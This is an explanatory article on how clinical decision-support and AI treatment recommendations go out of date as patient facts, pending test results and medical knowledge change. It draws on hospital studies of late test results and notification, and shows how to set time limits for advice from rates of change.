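# How long an AI recommendation stays valid as the situation changes

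## What makes a recommendation go out of date

Hospital software called clinical decision support now advises clinicians on questions about individual patients, such as which antibiotic to start, what dose to give, or whether a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Some of this software follows fixed rules and some uses machine-learning models, but all of it works from the facts on record at one moment. Those facts can change before somebody acts on the recommendation. A recommendation is stale if nobody assessing the case now would still give it.

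*Treatment Challenges After Discharge* (Coffey, 2010), a case published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, shows how this can go wrong. A family brought a confused 66-year-old man to an emergency department. Routine tests pointed to a urinary tract infection. Staff took a urine culture, which grows the bacteria in the sample to show which antibiotics work against them. They admitted him on the antibiotic vancomycin, and by day 3 he was much better. The team switched him to an oral antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and sent him home with a plan to see his primary care physician in two weeks.

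Two days after he left, the culture result came back and showed that the infection was not sensitive to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. None of the hospital clinicians responsible for him reviewed the result, nobody forwarded it to his own doctor, and he kept taking the drug. Eleven days after going home, he returned disoriented, with low blood pressure and a very high white cell count, and the hospital admitted him with severe sepsis. The admitting nurse noticed the old result. He recovered fully on the right antibiotic after a week in hospital.

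A clinician gave this advice, but an AI's advice could go out of date in the same way. Someone chose a drug on the facts available on day 3, the patient kept taking it, and when a fact arrived that should have changed the choice, nothing linked the two. AI systems already make choices of this kind. *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* (Howard, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that picks an antibiotic when a clinician sends the urine culture. In a simulation on the records of 336 emergency patients, its pick worked against the patient's bacteria in 83.6% of cases, against 79.5% for the drugs doctors had prescribed, a difference that could be due to chance. So in about one case in six, the culture would later have overturned the algorithm's advice. A better algorithm would lower that rate but could hardly bring it to zero while conventional cultures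 take 48 to 72 hours (Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*). The same review found ten studies of such systems in hospitalized adults, and in three of them clinicians were using the system to treat real patients.

A recommendation can go out of date even if it was right when it was made. Coffey mainly criticizes the missing follow-up, not the choice of drug at discharge. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction by replaying 300 hospital and benchmark cases step by step and judging each AI decision only on the evidence available at that step. They point out that a recommendation that was appropriate at one step may need revision at the next, when new tests or a change in the patient alter the right course. They also tried correcting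 the AI systems' errors. Spelling out the right action fixed 73.6% of the errors, but a new and potentially unsafe decision followed within two steps in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% after a bare instruction to reconsider. Some of that increase probably comes from systems still following the correction after the evidence had changed, but not all of it does, since Chen and colleagues also count new errors that had nothing to do with the correction.

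### Three times to keep apart

An AI system reads the facts, then issues a recommendation, and then somebody uses it. The recommendation's age counts from when the system read the facts. Software tends to display when the recommendation was issued, which makes it look newer than it is.

Suppose a nurse draws blood at 06:00, the laboratory reports the result at 08:00, a dosing program issues its advice at 09:00 and another nurse gives the drug at 14:00. The advice was issued five hours before the second nurse acts on it, but it describes the patient as he was eight hours earlier. The time of reading for a laboratory value should therefore be when the sample was taken, not when the program fetched the result. For the same reason, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, ask evaluators of clinical AI to record the times of collection, result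 and availability separately, and note that these can be hours apart.

A fact can be out of date even if it was just collected. Creatinine, the blood marker that doctors use to judge kidney function, can lag the real decline by hours to days, as Yang and colleagues also note. A sample taken a minute ago may therefore reflect how well the kidneys were working the day before.

People often act on a recommendation repeatedly over a period of time. The man with the urine infection acted on his discharge advice every time he took a dose. Nobody had grounds to stop him for the first two days, but each dose over the next nine days followed out-of-date advice, because the laboratory record now contained those grounds.

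### Four ways advice becomes stale

A recommended drug dose can go out of date when the patient's kidney function changes. Many antibiotics leave the body through the kidneys, so the right dose depends on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. Acute infection often lowers clearance temporarily. In the case report *Successful treatment of a unique case of solitary primary iliopsoas abscess*, a patient's clearance rose from 11.4 mL/min on admission to 22.8 by day 2. Dosing software that correctly followed its rules and cut the dose to match the admission value would have been underdosing a patient with a serious infection within two days. The doctors avoided this by basing the dose of the second antibiotic on the patient's clearance before the illness.

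Cases like that patient's are common. According to the same report, more than half of patients who arrive with an acute infection and injured kidneys recover from the kidney injury within 48 hours. An expert consensus, *The place of new antibiotics for Gram-negative bacterial infections in intensive care*, therefore suggests leaving the dose alone for the first 24 hours of treatment and then adjusting it to kidney function. The reasoning is that underdosing these drugs is the greater danger early on. The review *Renal Dosing of Antibiotics* (2019) suggests that dose cuts for such short-lived kidney injury help explain why three newer antibiotics carry warnings of weaker results in patients with reduced kidney function.

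*Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes the patient's state as a process over time, which the text given to a language model only partly captures. Advice that looks safe based on the latest laboratory values may be unsafe given their trend. A system that updates these values but keeps no history can miss this.

A recommendation can also go out of date without any change in the patient, when a pending result arrives from a test ordered before the decision. In the urine case, the bacteria were, as far as anyone knows, resistant all along, but the hospital could not have known this until the patient's second day at home. *AI-Based Treatment Recommendations Enhance Speed and Accuracy in Bacteremia Management* (Gomez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often later results changed an AI system's recommendation for 117 patients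 in Lima with bacteria in the blood. The system issued one recommendation from a rapid genetic test, at a median of 16.8 hours after blood collection, and another at 46.3 hours, when the conventional culture results were in. The preferred antibiotic differed in 19.7% of cases. The two recommendations agreed 95% of the time for the most common species, *Escherichia coli*, so the chance that the recommendation will change depends a good deal on what the test finds. Some differences were minor, such as a change from penicillin to ampicillin, a close relative. The early recommendation still looks worth having because it comes roughly 29 hours sooner, but someone should review it when the culture results are due.

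Sometimes a recommendation is out of date because someone has already done what it advises. A reminder to give a drug is out of date once a nurse has given it, and following it then means a double dose. Sepsis warnings can have a milder form of this problem. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined a widely used warning system across 145,885 visits to two Texas emergency departments. Among the 2,253 visits with both a warning and sepsis, half of the warnings came after the sepsis had begun, and Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that clinicians were often treating it without the software's help. This evidence is indirect because the study compared the timing of the warnings with the onset of sepsis, not with the first dose of treatment.

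Yang and colleagues describe a test that comes closer. It uses the AUROC, a standard score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An early version of the same sepsis model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning lowered the score to 0.47, so much of the model's apparent predictive ability probably came from the clinicians' own response. An updated version's score barely dropped under a similar test, so not all sepsis models have this weakness.

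Finally, medical knowledge changes. If a drug regulator publishes a new warning halfway through a three-month prescription, the advice behind the prescription becomes stale even though the patient and the test results haven't changed. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) points out that a document a language model looks up before answering can be good evidence on one date and misleading on a later one, even if its text stays the same. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that medical guidelines can become outdated in the years between revisions, and that a model with no access to outside sources may have learned standards that experts have since replaced.

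### Why this is not model drift

All four cases differ from model drift, a better-known problem with a similar sound. Drift is a decline in a system's accuracy across patients. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define it by comparing groups: take a measure of performance m, such as accuracy, and compute it on recent patients and on the original validation patients. The model has degraded when

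m(recent) < m(validation) − δ,

where δ is a margin fixed in advance. No single patient can show this.

Staleness concerns one patient and one piece of advice. Write f(x, k) for the recommendation that follows from facts x and medical knowledge k. Advice based on a reading at time s is stale at a later time t when

f(x at t, k at t) ≠ f(x at s, k at s).

Nothing in this says that f is inaccurate. A flawless system produces stale advice whenever the facts move and nobody asks it again.

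The two problems also develop at different speeds. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models predicting death stayed effective for more than a year after training, whereas the kidney values above doubled in two days. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, over 198,494 hospital visits. Weekly checks of its performance over nearly six months detected no drift. Yet recalculating so often would make little sense unless a patient's risk could change within the hour. A hospital that monitored this model only for drift would have found no problem, but it would not have learned whether staff were acting on old scores.

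Drift and stale recommendations also need different remedies. Retraining addresses drift, while a stale recommendation needs somebody to look at the case again. The distinction is less clear when medical knowledge changes. Guan and colleagues reasonably list outdated knowledge among the causes of model degradation, since a model trained before a guideline changed will give the old advice to every patient concerned. Asking that model to reassess a case won't help, because it will give the same answer. A fresh assessment therefore has to use current medical knowledge as well as current facts about the patient.

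### The remedies and what they cost

The urine case can illustrate some terms used from here on. The basis of a recommendation is the set of facts, assumptions and medical knowledge on which it rests. Here it included the assumption that the new antibiotic would work against bacteria that nobody had yet identified. A time limit is the age at which a recommendation lapses unless someone confirms it. A limit of three days after discharge would have forced a second look one day after the culture result came in. A trigger is an event that forces a new assessment, and the obvious one here was the culture result. The new assessment, called re-evaluation, may confirm the advice, change it or end in withdrawal. Withdrawal means that the advice no longer stands, whether or not anything replaces it. Because the man had an active infection, withdrawal without a replacement would itself have been dangerous.

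Each of these devices eventually requires someone's attention, which declines with use. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the federal agency that published the urine case, describes clinicians who become desensitized to warnings and then ignore them or respond badly. The term covers a declining response both to many alerts and to many irrelevant ones. This is a safety problem because clinicians who have learned to dismiss trivial alerts go on to dismiss critical ones.

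If a system rarely reassesses its advice, stale advice stays in use, as it did for those nine days, but if it sends a notice at every reassessment, people learn to ignore the notices. Late test results are an example. According to figures Coffey cites, almost 10% of tests still pending at discharge potentially require a physician to act. If a system messaged a doctor about every late result, about nine in ten messages would waste the doctor's time, though the urine culture was one of the results that did need action.

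Software can reassess a recommendation without notifying anyone. The model that Dutta and colleagues studied recalculated its scores throughout the study, but clinicians never saw them. These checks demand almost no one's attention, so software can run them as often as the data allow. Messages do demand attention, and it is hard to decide which changes justify sending one.

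## Recording what the advice depends on, and the lesson of late test results

In the urine infection case, nothing connected the late culture result to the prescription it should have changed. Software can make that connection if it stores the advice with the information it was based on when the system gives the advice.

### What to store with a recommendation

The record needs to include the values the system used, when each was measured, the assumptions used in place of facts nobody had yet, and the pending results. For each pending result, it should state what each possible finding would change. It also needs to name the person who has to act if a finding changes the advice.

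The table shows such a record for an invented patient. She is going home with an infected leg wound, and a decision support program has suggested the antibiotic cephalexin.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Cephalexin by mouth for 7 days, issued Tuesday 09:00 |
| Values used | Creatinine clearance 75 mL/min (blood drawn Tuesday 06:10); temperature 37.4 °C (Tuesday 08:00); no penicillin allergy (patient asked on Monday) |
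| Assumption | Cephalexin works against the bacteria in the wound |
| Medical knowledge | Hospital antibiotic guideline, March 2026 version |
| Pending: wound culture | Sample taken Monday 15:00, final result expected by Thursday |
| – grows MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus | Cephalexin will not work; change the drug the same day |
| – grows bacteria sensitive to cephalexin | Keep the drug; no message |
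| – grows nothing | Keep the drug for now; consider stopping early if the diagnosis was doubtful |
| Pending: blood culture | Sample taken Monday 15:00, final result expected by Saturday |
| – grows anything | Phone the patient the same day and decide whether she must return |
| – grows nothing | No change; no message |
| Owner | Dr. Moreno, who discharged her; Dr. Lind covers from Friday |

Much of this is easy to collect. The program has already read the laboratory values, so it can log them with their times. For a language model, the log should list the data the model received, because the model's explanation of its advice may leave out something that influenced that advice.

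The rows on what each finding would change take more thought, and they largely determine how a result is handled. When the wound culture comes back, software looks up every live recommendation that lists that sample and finds the matching row. It either files the result without a message or sends Dr. Moreno the result, the original decision and the change to make. A finding that matches no row should also go to her, since nobody planned for it.

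The row for a negative result is easy to forget. In *Implementation and Evaluation of an Automated Email Notification System*, Dalal, Schnipper and colleagues point out that a negative culture can lead a doctor to stop antibiotics sooner if the case for them was weak. They therefore kept normal results in the system's emails, although one doctor complained that all of his results were negative.

The expected dates let software detect when a result never arrives, such as when the laboratory loses the sample. Culture results can also arrive in stages. Vepraskas, Chou and colleagues (2024) report in *An Interprofessional Initiative to Address Tests Pending at Discharge* that 1,102 late results at a Wisconsin children's hospital produced 1,567 messages, because the laboratory updated some results daily until they were final. So an early "no growth" result should not close the wound culture row.

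### How often a late result matters

Hospitals have been counting late test results for two decades, mostly those that arrive after the patient has gone home. The standard figures come from *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (Roy, Poon and colleagues, 2005), which covered 2,644 consecutive discharges from two academic hospitals between February and June 2004. For 1,095 patients (41%), at least one result came back after they left. A physician reviewer judged 191 of the 2,033 late results (9.4%) potentially actionable, meaning that they might call for a change in the patient's care.

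Roy and colleagues then asked the patients' doctors about these results and received 105 answers. In 65 cases the doctor had not known about the result. The doctors agreed that 24 of those 65 were actionable and that 8 needed urgent action. The researchers could not determine whether any patient was harmed because a doctor did not know about a result.

A hospital that sent a notice for every late result would therefore send

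2,033 ÷ 191 ≈ 10.6

notices for each potentially actionable one. Even that may be optimistic. The treating doctors accepted only 37% of the reviewer's choices among the results they had missed. If they would have accepted the same share of all 191, the ratio becomes about 29 notices for each result that the treating doctor would act on.

Newer counts are no more encouraging. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* (Bechir and Bechir, 2025), a review, reports that 2% to 11% of late culture results require a change in care. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a 356-bed hospital in Texas sent a pharmacist an alert whenever a discharged patient's culture grew something. *P-853. Assessment of Pharmacist Led Follow-up of Microbiology Results Post Hospitalization* (Shah, Yalamanchili and Aly, 2026) counts 1,088 alerts for 496 patients, 87 of whom needed the pharmacist to intervene.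 That is 12.5 alerts for each patient who needed intervention, even though the software had already excluded every negative culture. One patient could generate several alerts, so this ratio isn't strictly comparable with the 2004 ratio.

Filtering for abnormal results alone thus leaves a lot of noise. A record of what each finding would change allows a better filter, and some arithmetic shows what it might gain. Take N late results, A of them actionable. If a filter passes a share s of the actionable results and a share f of the others, the number of messages per actionable result caught is

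(sA + f(N − A)) ÷ sA.

With the 2004 numbers and invented but plausible rates of s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, this comes to about 2 instead of 10.6. But the filter misses about 10 of the 191 actionable results, so the hospital still needs a slower check on the results it files without a message.

Without such a record, the next doctor depends on the discharge summary, the letter that describes the hospital stay, and these summaries used to often leave out pending tests. In *Adequacy of hospital discharge summaries in documenting tests with pending results*, Were, Li and colleagues (2009) checked the summaries of 668 patients who had results pending. The summaries listed only 482 of 2,927 pending tests (16%), and three quarters listed none. About a third gave no details of who would follow up.

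Software has since made it easy to list pending tests. Aniemeka, Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested a template that inserts them automatically (*Automating a Pending Labs List Into Discharge Summaries*). The share of summaries with a complete list rose from 26.9% to 90.4%, but doctors were no more likely than before to write a follow-up note when the results came in. This may be partly because a list of test names doesn't include the reason for each test or the action to take.

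Messages about late test results can also stay open for a long time. Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this at their Virginia children's hospital in *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, after a urine culture was missed. A resident had ordered the culture overnight, the team that discharged the child the next day did not know about it, and the child came back days later with a severe infection that needed intensive care. Over the previous year, clinicians had taken an average of 8.4 days to mark a result message as done, longer than a seven-day course of antibiotics, and department averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days. These figures overstate the delay in treatment, because a doctor can act on a result and leave the message open.

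### What notification achieved

The obvious remedy is to email the doctor when the result comes in. Three randomized trials have tested this, but all were at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which is a narrow base. Whitehead, Williams and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Interventions to Improve Follow-Up of Laboratory Test Results Pending at Discharge*, which reviewed the two earlier trials and rated the evidence only "suggestive".

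The first trial, which ran from February 2009 to June 2010, came closest to using a record like the one above. Its software compared each positive culture with the antibiotics the patient had gone home on, and emailed the hospital doctor and the outpatient doctor only if those drugs did not adequately treat the infection. Documented follow-up within three days rose from 13% of results to 28%, according to Bechir and Bechir. The filter seems to have selected useful results, since hospital doctors said in 45 of 77 answers that the result had changed their assessment and plans. Even so, 70 of the 97 results in the email group had no documented follow-up within three days.

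Dalal and colleagues ran the second trial from October 2010 to May 2011 and covered tests of every kind except a few, such as blood gases. Once a clerk recorded that a patient had left the bed, the system listed that patient's unfinished tests. It checked the list just after midnight each day and emailed any new results to the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the hospital stay. The patient's primary care doctor got a copy if that doctor was on the hospital's email network. The system grouped the tests so that a doctor got at most one email per patient per day for each group. Attending physicians received about 1.6 emails per discharged patient, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Design and implementation of an automated email notification system*.

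The researchers randomly assigned attending physicians and primary care doctors to the emails or to usual care, and included a patient only if both of the patient's doctors were in the same group. They surveyed the doctors about 72 hours after the last result. In the email group, 76% of attending physicians and 57% of primary care doctors knew of the results, compared with 38% and 33% under usual care. For results that the doctors considered actionable, 59% of attending physicians in the email group were aware of them, compared with 29% under usual care, but this is based on only 55 answers. Attending physicians returned only 62% of their surveys and primary care doctors only 43%, and doctors who answer email surveys may also be more likely to read email notices.

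So email roughly doubled awareness. The third trial used the same kind of system from June 2011 to May 2012 and measured whether doctors acted on the results. Reviewers identified 253 actionable results among 3,378 and found documented action on 60.7% of them in the email group and 56.3% under usual care, a difference well within chance, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Tests Pending at Discharge* (2018). About 40% of actionable results had no documented follow-up, with or without the emails. The investigators concluded that notification alone is not enough, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of automated notification on follow-up of actionable tests* (2019).

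Timing probably explains part of why awareness doubled while action barely changed. The awareness survey went out three days after the result, whereas reviewers in the third trial could count an action taken weeks later. Many doctors under usual care presumably found the result eventually, perhaps at the patient's next visit. Consistent with this, the median time to a documented action was 9 days with the emails and 14 without. Acting five days sooner is worthwhile for a vitamin deficiency or a slow-growing tumor, but 9 days is usually too late when the result concerns an antibiotic.

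The 40% figure may overstate the gap, because doctors don't write down everything they do. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) phoned doctors at a Houston veterans' hospital about 111 abnormal scans with no follow-up on record. The calls showed that 19 of them did not lack timely follow-up. If the Boston doctors were similar, the true gap would be nearer a third than 40%. The neglected results also varied in importance. Patient Safety Solutions lists 25 abnormal vitamin levels, six cancers and four positive cultures among them.

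A prompt to reconsider treatment did little better than a notice of a result. *Effectiveness of an Electronic Automated Antibiotic Time Out Alert* (2021) compared patients treated for bacteria in the blood before and after a hospital introduced an automatic reminder to review the antibiotic. With the reminder, somewhat more patients had their treatment changed within 24 hours of the final culture result, but the difference was not statistically significant.

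### Where the chain breaks

Someone has to receive a late test result, recognize which earlier decision it affects, and act on it. Hospitals have failed at each of these steps.

Some results never reach a doctor who can use them. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, investigated why doctors at the same Houston hospital often failed to respond to positive stool tests for bowel cancer. Patients mailed or brought in their test cards, and if a card did not name the doctor, laboratory staff recorded a laboratory colleague as having ordered the test. The software should then have alerted the patient's primary care doctor too, but it was misconfigured, and more than a third of the positive results went only to the laboratory. Of those results, 29.9% had no follow-up within 30 days. After the software was corrected,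 the figure fell to 5.4% and stayed low for the four months the researchers checked.

That is a far larger effect than any of the email trials produced, probably because these doctors had received nothing before the repair. Nobody had noticed the fault, which also shows that a hospital has to count the alerts that arrive. Dalal and colleagues had similar gaps even in a trial. Of 441 patients, 88 had no primary care doctor on file. The researchers excluded another 32 because the system had missed a result or failed to send an alert, so the awareness figures leave out those failures.

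A result may reach a doctor who does not know why the test was ordered. *Lost in transition* (2014) used surveys from the second Boston trial to compare the answers of the attending physician and the primary care doctor for 98 patients. For 27 of them, one doctor thought a result needed action and the other did not. Agreement was only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When only the attending physician saw a need to act, the result was usually from a culture or another test for infection, whose meaning depends on what the hospital team suspected and prescribed. Emailing both doctors cannot settle such a disagreement. Usually only the hospital team knows the reason for the test, and the best time to write it down is when they order the test or accept the advice.

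Evidence from British general practice suggests that explicit instructions help. *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults* (2026) counted 551 specific requests to family doctors in discharge summaries, such as starting a drug or repeating a blood test. In 50 cases (9%), the practice neither carried out the request nor recorded why. That is much better than 40%, but the comparison is loose because most of the requests concerned medication and were easier to carry out than interpreting a late biopsy.

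Reading a result does not guarantee action either. In the Houston imaging study, Singh and colleagues tracked 1,196 alerts about seriously abnormal scans of outpatients from November 2007 to June 2008. After two weeks, doctors had not opened 18.1% of the alerts, and after four weeks, 92 alerts (7.7%) had received no timely follow-up. Follow-up was missing for 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some doctors had seen the scan report without opening the alert, which helps explain why unopened alerts were followed up almost as often. Eleven of the 92 scans without timely follow-up led to a new diagnosis of cancer.

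Many systems treat a result as dealt with once somebody has clicked on it. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011) describes two veterans' hospitals where an alert left the doctor's screen after processing and was hard to find again. Some doctors left their notes unsigned so that the software would keep reminding them. The record for the leg wound should therefore stay open until Dr. Moreno changes the prescription or writes down why she is keeping it.

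### Who owns the result

In the imaging study, sending an alert to a second doctor was associated with worse follow-up. The odds that nobody acted in time were about twice as high when two doctors received the alert as when one did (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows* reports that 53 of the 92 neglected alerts had gone to at least two doctors. Singh and colleagues suspect that each doctor assumed the other was dealing with it, and seven of the doctors they phoned volunteered that following up was someone else's job.

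The second alert may not have caused all of this. The software sent it only when someone other than the patient's regular doctor, such as a trainee or specialist, had ordered the scan, and care split between two people is riskier even without a second alert. In the second Boston trial, two doctors also received each email, and awareness went up. But that email was addressed to the attending physician, whom hospital policy made responsible, with a copy to the primary care doctor. Dalal and colleagues decided against making the doctor who ordered the test responsible, because that was typically a trainee or other junior clinician, and many of them treat a patient during a stay.

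Few hospitals seem to have settled the question so clearly. For *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*, Wright, Lennox and colleagues (2020) interviewed five practitioners in Australia and heard of no consistent rule about who is responsible for a result or when that responsibility ends. In Krishnasamy and colleagues' small survey at one Virginia hospital, only 3 of 25 hospital pediatricians thought it was always or often clear who should follow up a late result. According to *The rules of actionable reporting*, 45% of the 96 delegates polled at a European radiology congress in 2026 had no formal policy for alerting the doctor who had requested a scan.

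Dividing the work by difficulty can leave two people doing the same job. The Wisconsin hospital gave nurse case managers a list of simple tests to follow up and left the complicated ones with the doctors. Case managers checked a shared inbox twice a day, but the doctors had usually seen the results already. Even after the hospital stopped sending doctors the simple results, many kept looking them up because they still felt responsible. Vepraskas and colleagues ended the pilot after six months. They also report that the doctors worked on the wards one week at a time and might not open the record system for several weeks in between, which is why an owner needs a substitute.

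Other hospitals have given the whole task to staff with time set aside for it. At four Mayo Clinic hospitals, pharmacists trained in infectious diseases went through a list of late microbiology results every weekday. After checking a patient, the pharmacist pressed a button to take the patient off the list, and any later change to the result put the patient back on it. *Impact of pharmacist-led microbiology result follow-up post-discharge* (Van Abel, Virk and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,792 hospital stays between 2019 and early 2023. The pharmacists intervened in 29% of them, and the median time from a new result to its review was about 27 hours. In a sample of 200 interventions, the researchers judged that 12% had averted possible serious harm, such as sending a patient home on a drug that did not work against the bacteria in their blood.

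This is the most promising arrangement that hospitals have described, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on emails. Van Abel and colleagues had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these problems the patients' own doctors would have caught. Their list covered only patients whom an infection specialist had seen in hospital, and it left out urine cultures because these were numerous and rarely mattered to the specialists' cases. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to save a pharmacist's time, but it would also have dropped the results that went unnoticed in Virginia and in the urine infection case that Coffey described. A record attached to that man's prescription would have listed his urine culture, because the choice of drug depended on it.

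## Setting a time limit

The record for the leg wound covers test results that someone is waiting for, but many facts change when no test is pending. A patient's kidneys can recover or her potassium can rise without anyone knowing until the next blood test. A time limit helps by making staff review the advice after a set period, but if the period is too short, they spend their time confirming advice that is still good. To choose the limit, a hospital needs to know how quickly each kind of advice goes out of date.

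### Measuring how fast advice goes stale

The simplest way to find out how long a recommendation stays valid is to keep running the program on the same patients and count how often its answer changes. Zuyderland Medical Centre, a Dutch teaching hospital, already had the data because its medication-checking software ran every day on all inpatients. In *Clinical decision support system supported interventions in hospitalized older patients* (2024), Zwietering, Linkens and colleagues analyzed the hospital's 2018 alerts for patients aged 60 and over. The software applied 80 rules, most of which combined a drug with a laboratory value. For example, it raised a red alert if a patient on certain drugs had a potassium level above 5.5 or below 3.0 mmol/L. On each later day the alert either stayed red or turned green. Green meant that the software would no longer give the alert, so the original advice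 was stale.

The software produced 8,073 red alerts. For a week, the researchers followed the alerts from the 20 most common rules, which made up about 90% of the total. For most rules, the share of green alerts peaked on day 4 or 5, but the height of the peak varied widely. More than 70% of potassium alerts turned green, but fewer than 20% of alerts about levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, in patients with poor kidney function turned green without a pharmacist's help.

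A pharmacist reviewed the alerts and raised some of them with the patient's doctor. For most rules, alerts cleared at similar rates whether or not the pharmacist intervened. By day 2, for instance, 73.6% of potassium alerts with an intervention had cleared, compared with 68.6% of those without one. The interventions may still have helped, since the five differences the researchers singled out all favored intervention, and most rules had too few alerts to reveal a modest effect. But many alerts stop applying within days even if the pharmacist does nothing.

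The paper gives the number of patients as 3,574 in some places and 3,754 in others. The larger number is probably right, because the paper also reports 1,764 men (47.0%), which fits only a total of 3,754. The error does not affect the percentages of alerts.

### From a percentage to a number of hours

Suppose that advice of some kind goes stale at a constant rate r, so that its chance of going stale in the next hour does not depend on its age. The share that is stale after time t is then

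1 − exp(−rt).

Let e be the largest stale share that the hospital will accept. The advice should lapse when the stale share reaches e, which happens at

t = −ln(1 − e) ÷ r.

A single observation is enough to estimate r. If a share p was stale by time T, then r = −ln(1 − p) ÷ T.

For potassium alerts without a pharmacist's intervention, p was 68.6% after 48 hours, so r = −ln(0.314) ÷ 48 ≈ 0.024 per hour. With e = 10%, the limit is 0.105 ÷ 0.024, or about 4.4 hours. For levetiracetam alerts, p was 9.8% after three days, so the limit is about three days. The same software on the same wards would therefore need limits that differ by a factor of about 17.

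The choice of e matters just as much:

| Accepted stale share (e) | Potassium | Levetiracetam with poor kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 minutes | 7 hours |
| 5% | 2.1 hours | 1.5 days |
| 10% | 4.4 hours | 3.1 days |
| 25% | 12 hours | 8.4 days |

Which row to use depends on how much harm stale advice would do and how much work it takes to review the advice again, so data can't settle that choice. The value e is the share of advice that is stale when the time limit expires. If people use the advice at random times before then, a limit set for 10% means that about 5% of uses rely on stale advice.

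Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use the same formula for AI assistants whose users act on a decision hours or days later. They count age from when somebody last verified the facts. In the earlier example, blood was drawn at 06:00, dosing advice was issued at 09:00 and the drug was given at 14:00. If such advice went stale at the potassium rate, about 18% of it would be stale by 14:00. Drawing the blood at 09:00 instead would lower this only to 11%, because five hours would still pass between the advice and the dose. Merimi and colleagues call this limit a freshness ceiling, because better data at the time of the decision cannot remove the risk that builds up afterwards.

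Their version also covers advice that depends on several facts. If the facts change independently and the advice fails as soon as any one of them changes, the rates at which they change are added together. For example, if each of three facts alone would allow a limit of 12 hours, the limit for all three is 4 hours. In a sick patient, facts tend to change together, as when failing kidneys raise potassium, so the true limit is probably somewhat longer than this method gives.

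### Why these limits are only illustrations

Hospitals should not adopt the 4.4 hours or the 3 days as a time limit. The Zuyderland software checked each patient once a day, so nobody knows whether a potassium alert cleared after two hours or twenty, and a limit of a few hours is a guess. Daily checks also miss an alert that clears and comes back between two checks.

Search engines have the same problem because they revisit web pages at intervals and detect only whether a page has changed since the last visit. *Estimation of Web Page Change Rates*, a Google draft (Grimes and Ford, 2008), describes a page that changes seven times over eight intervals. A program that visits once per interval detects six changes, and one that visits half as often detects four. Taking logarithms, as in the formula above, corrects for much of this undercount. Simply dividing 68.6% by 48 hours would have given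 a potassium limit of 7.4 hours. But Cline and Loguinov showed that earlier methods of estimating change from periodic checks are biased unless the checks are extremely frequent or the changes follow a constant rate.

For levetiracetam, the rate was not constant. Of the alerts where the pharmacist had intervened, 13.5% were green on day 3. A constant rate would have raised that share from about 5% on day 1 to 29% on day 7, but it stayed roughly level all week, probably because the alerts covered two groups of patients, some whose kidneys recovered almost at once and others with lasting kidney disease. A three-day limit would suit neither group. It would be better to recheck the advice the next day and, if nothing has changed, leave it alone until something happens to the patient.

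The percentages also exclude every alert that the researchers classed as "unknown", meaning that the patient had gone home or somebody had stopped the drug. Advice to lower the dose of a drug that the patient no longer takes is stale, so excluding it can make the limit too long. Suppose there are 100 levetiracetam alerts, of which 30 are unknown and 7 of the other 70 have cleared by day 3. The recorded share is 10%, which gives a limit of three days. If doctors had stopped the drug in 15 of the unknown cases, the true share would be 22 out of 85, or 26%, and the limit would be about one day.

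Treatment distorts the figures in another way. "Without intervention" means only that the pharmacist did not intervene. The patient's doctor may well have noticed the abnormal potassium and corrected it, as Zwietering and colleagues suggest. The 4.4 hours may therefore mostly reflect how quickly doctors at Zuyderland treat potassium problems. An untreated patient's potassium may stay abnormal for much longer. If the warning disappeared after 4.4 hours, it would disappear for the patients who still needed it. When a warning like this reaches its limit, the software should check the potassium again and keep the warning if no new value is available.

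A hospital could fix most of these problems by rerunning the software whenever a new laboratory value arrives and recording whether each alert cleared because of treatment, a stopped drug or a change in the patient. With enough cases, it could then plot the share of stale advice against age and use the age at which the curve crosses e as the limit, without assuming a constant rate.

New kinds of advice have no such history. If the first ten cases all remain valid for a day, the estimated rate is zero and the advice never lapses, which is plainly the wrong conclusion to draw from ten cases. Grimes and Ford solved this for new web pages by starting each one with two invented observations, one interval with a change and one without. They chose the lengths of these intervals to match how often pages in general change. They then estimated r from the equation

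sum of t ÷ (exp(rt) − 1) over intervals with a change = total length of intervals without one.

Suppose a hospital adopts a new dosing rule and has no real cases yet, so it starts the estimate with two invented intervals of three days each, based on similar rules. The equation gives r = 0.23 per day and a 10% limit of 11 hours. After ten one-day checks with no change, r falls to 0.07 per day and the limit grows to a day and a half.

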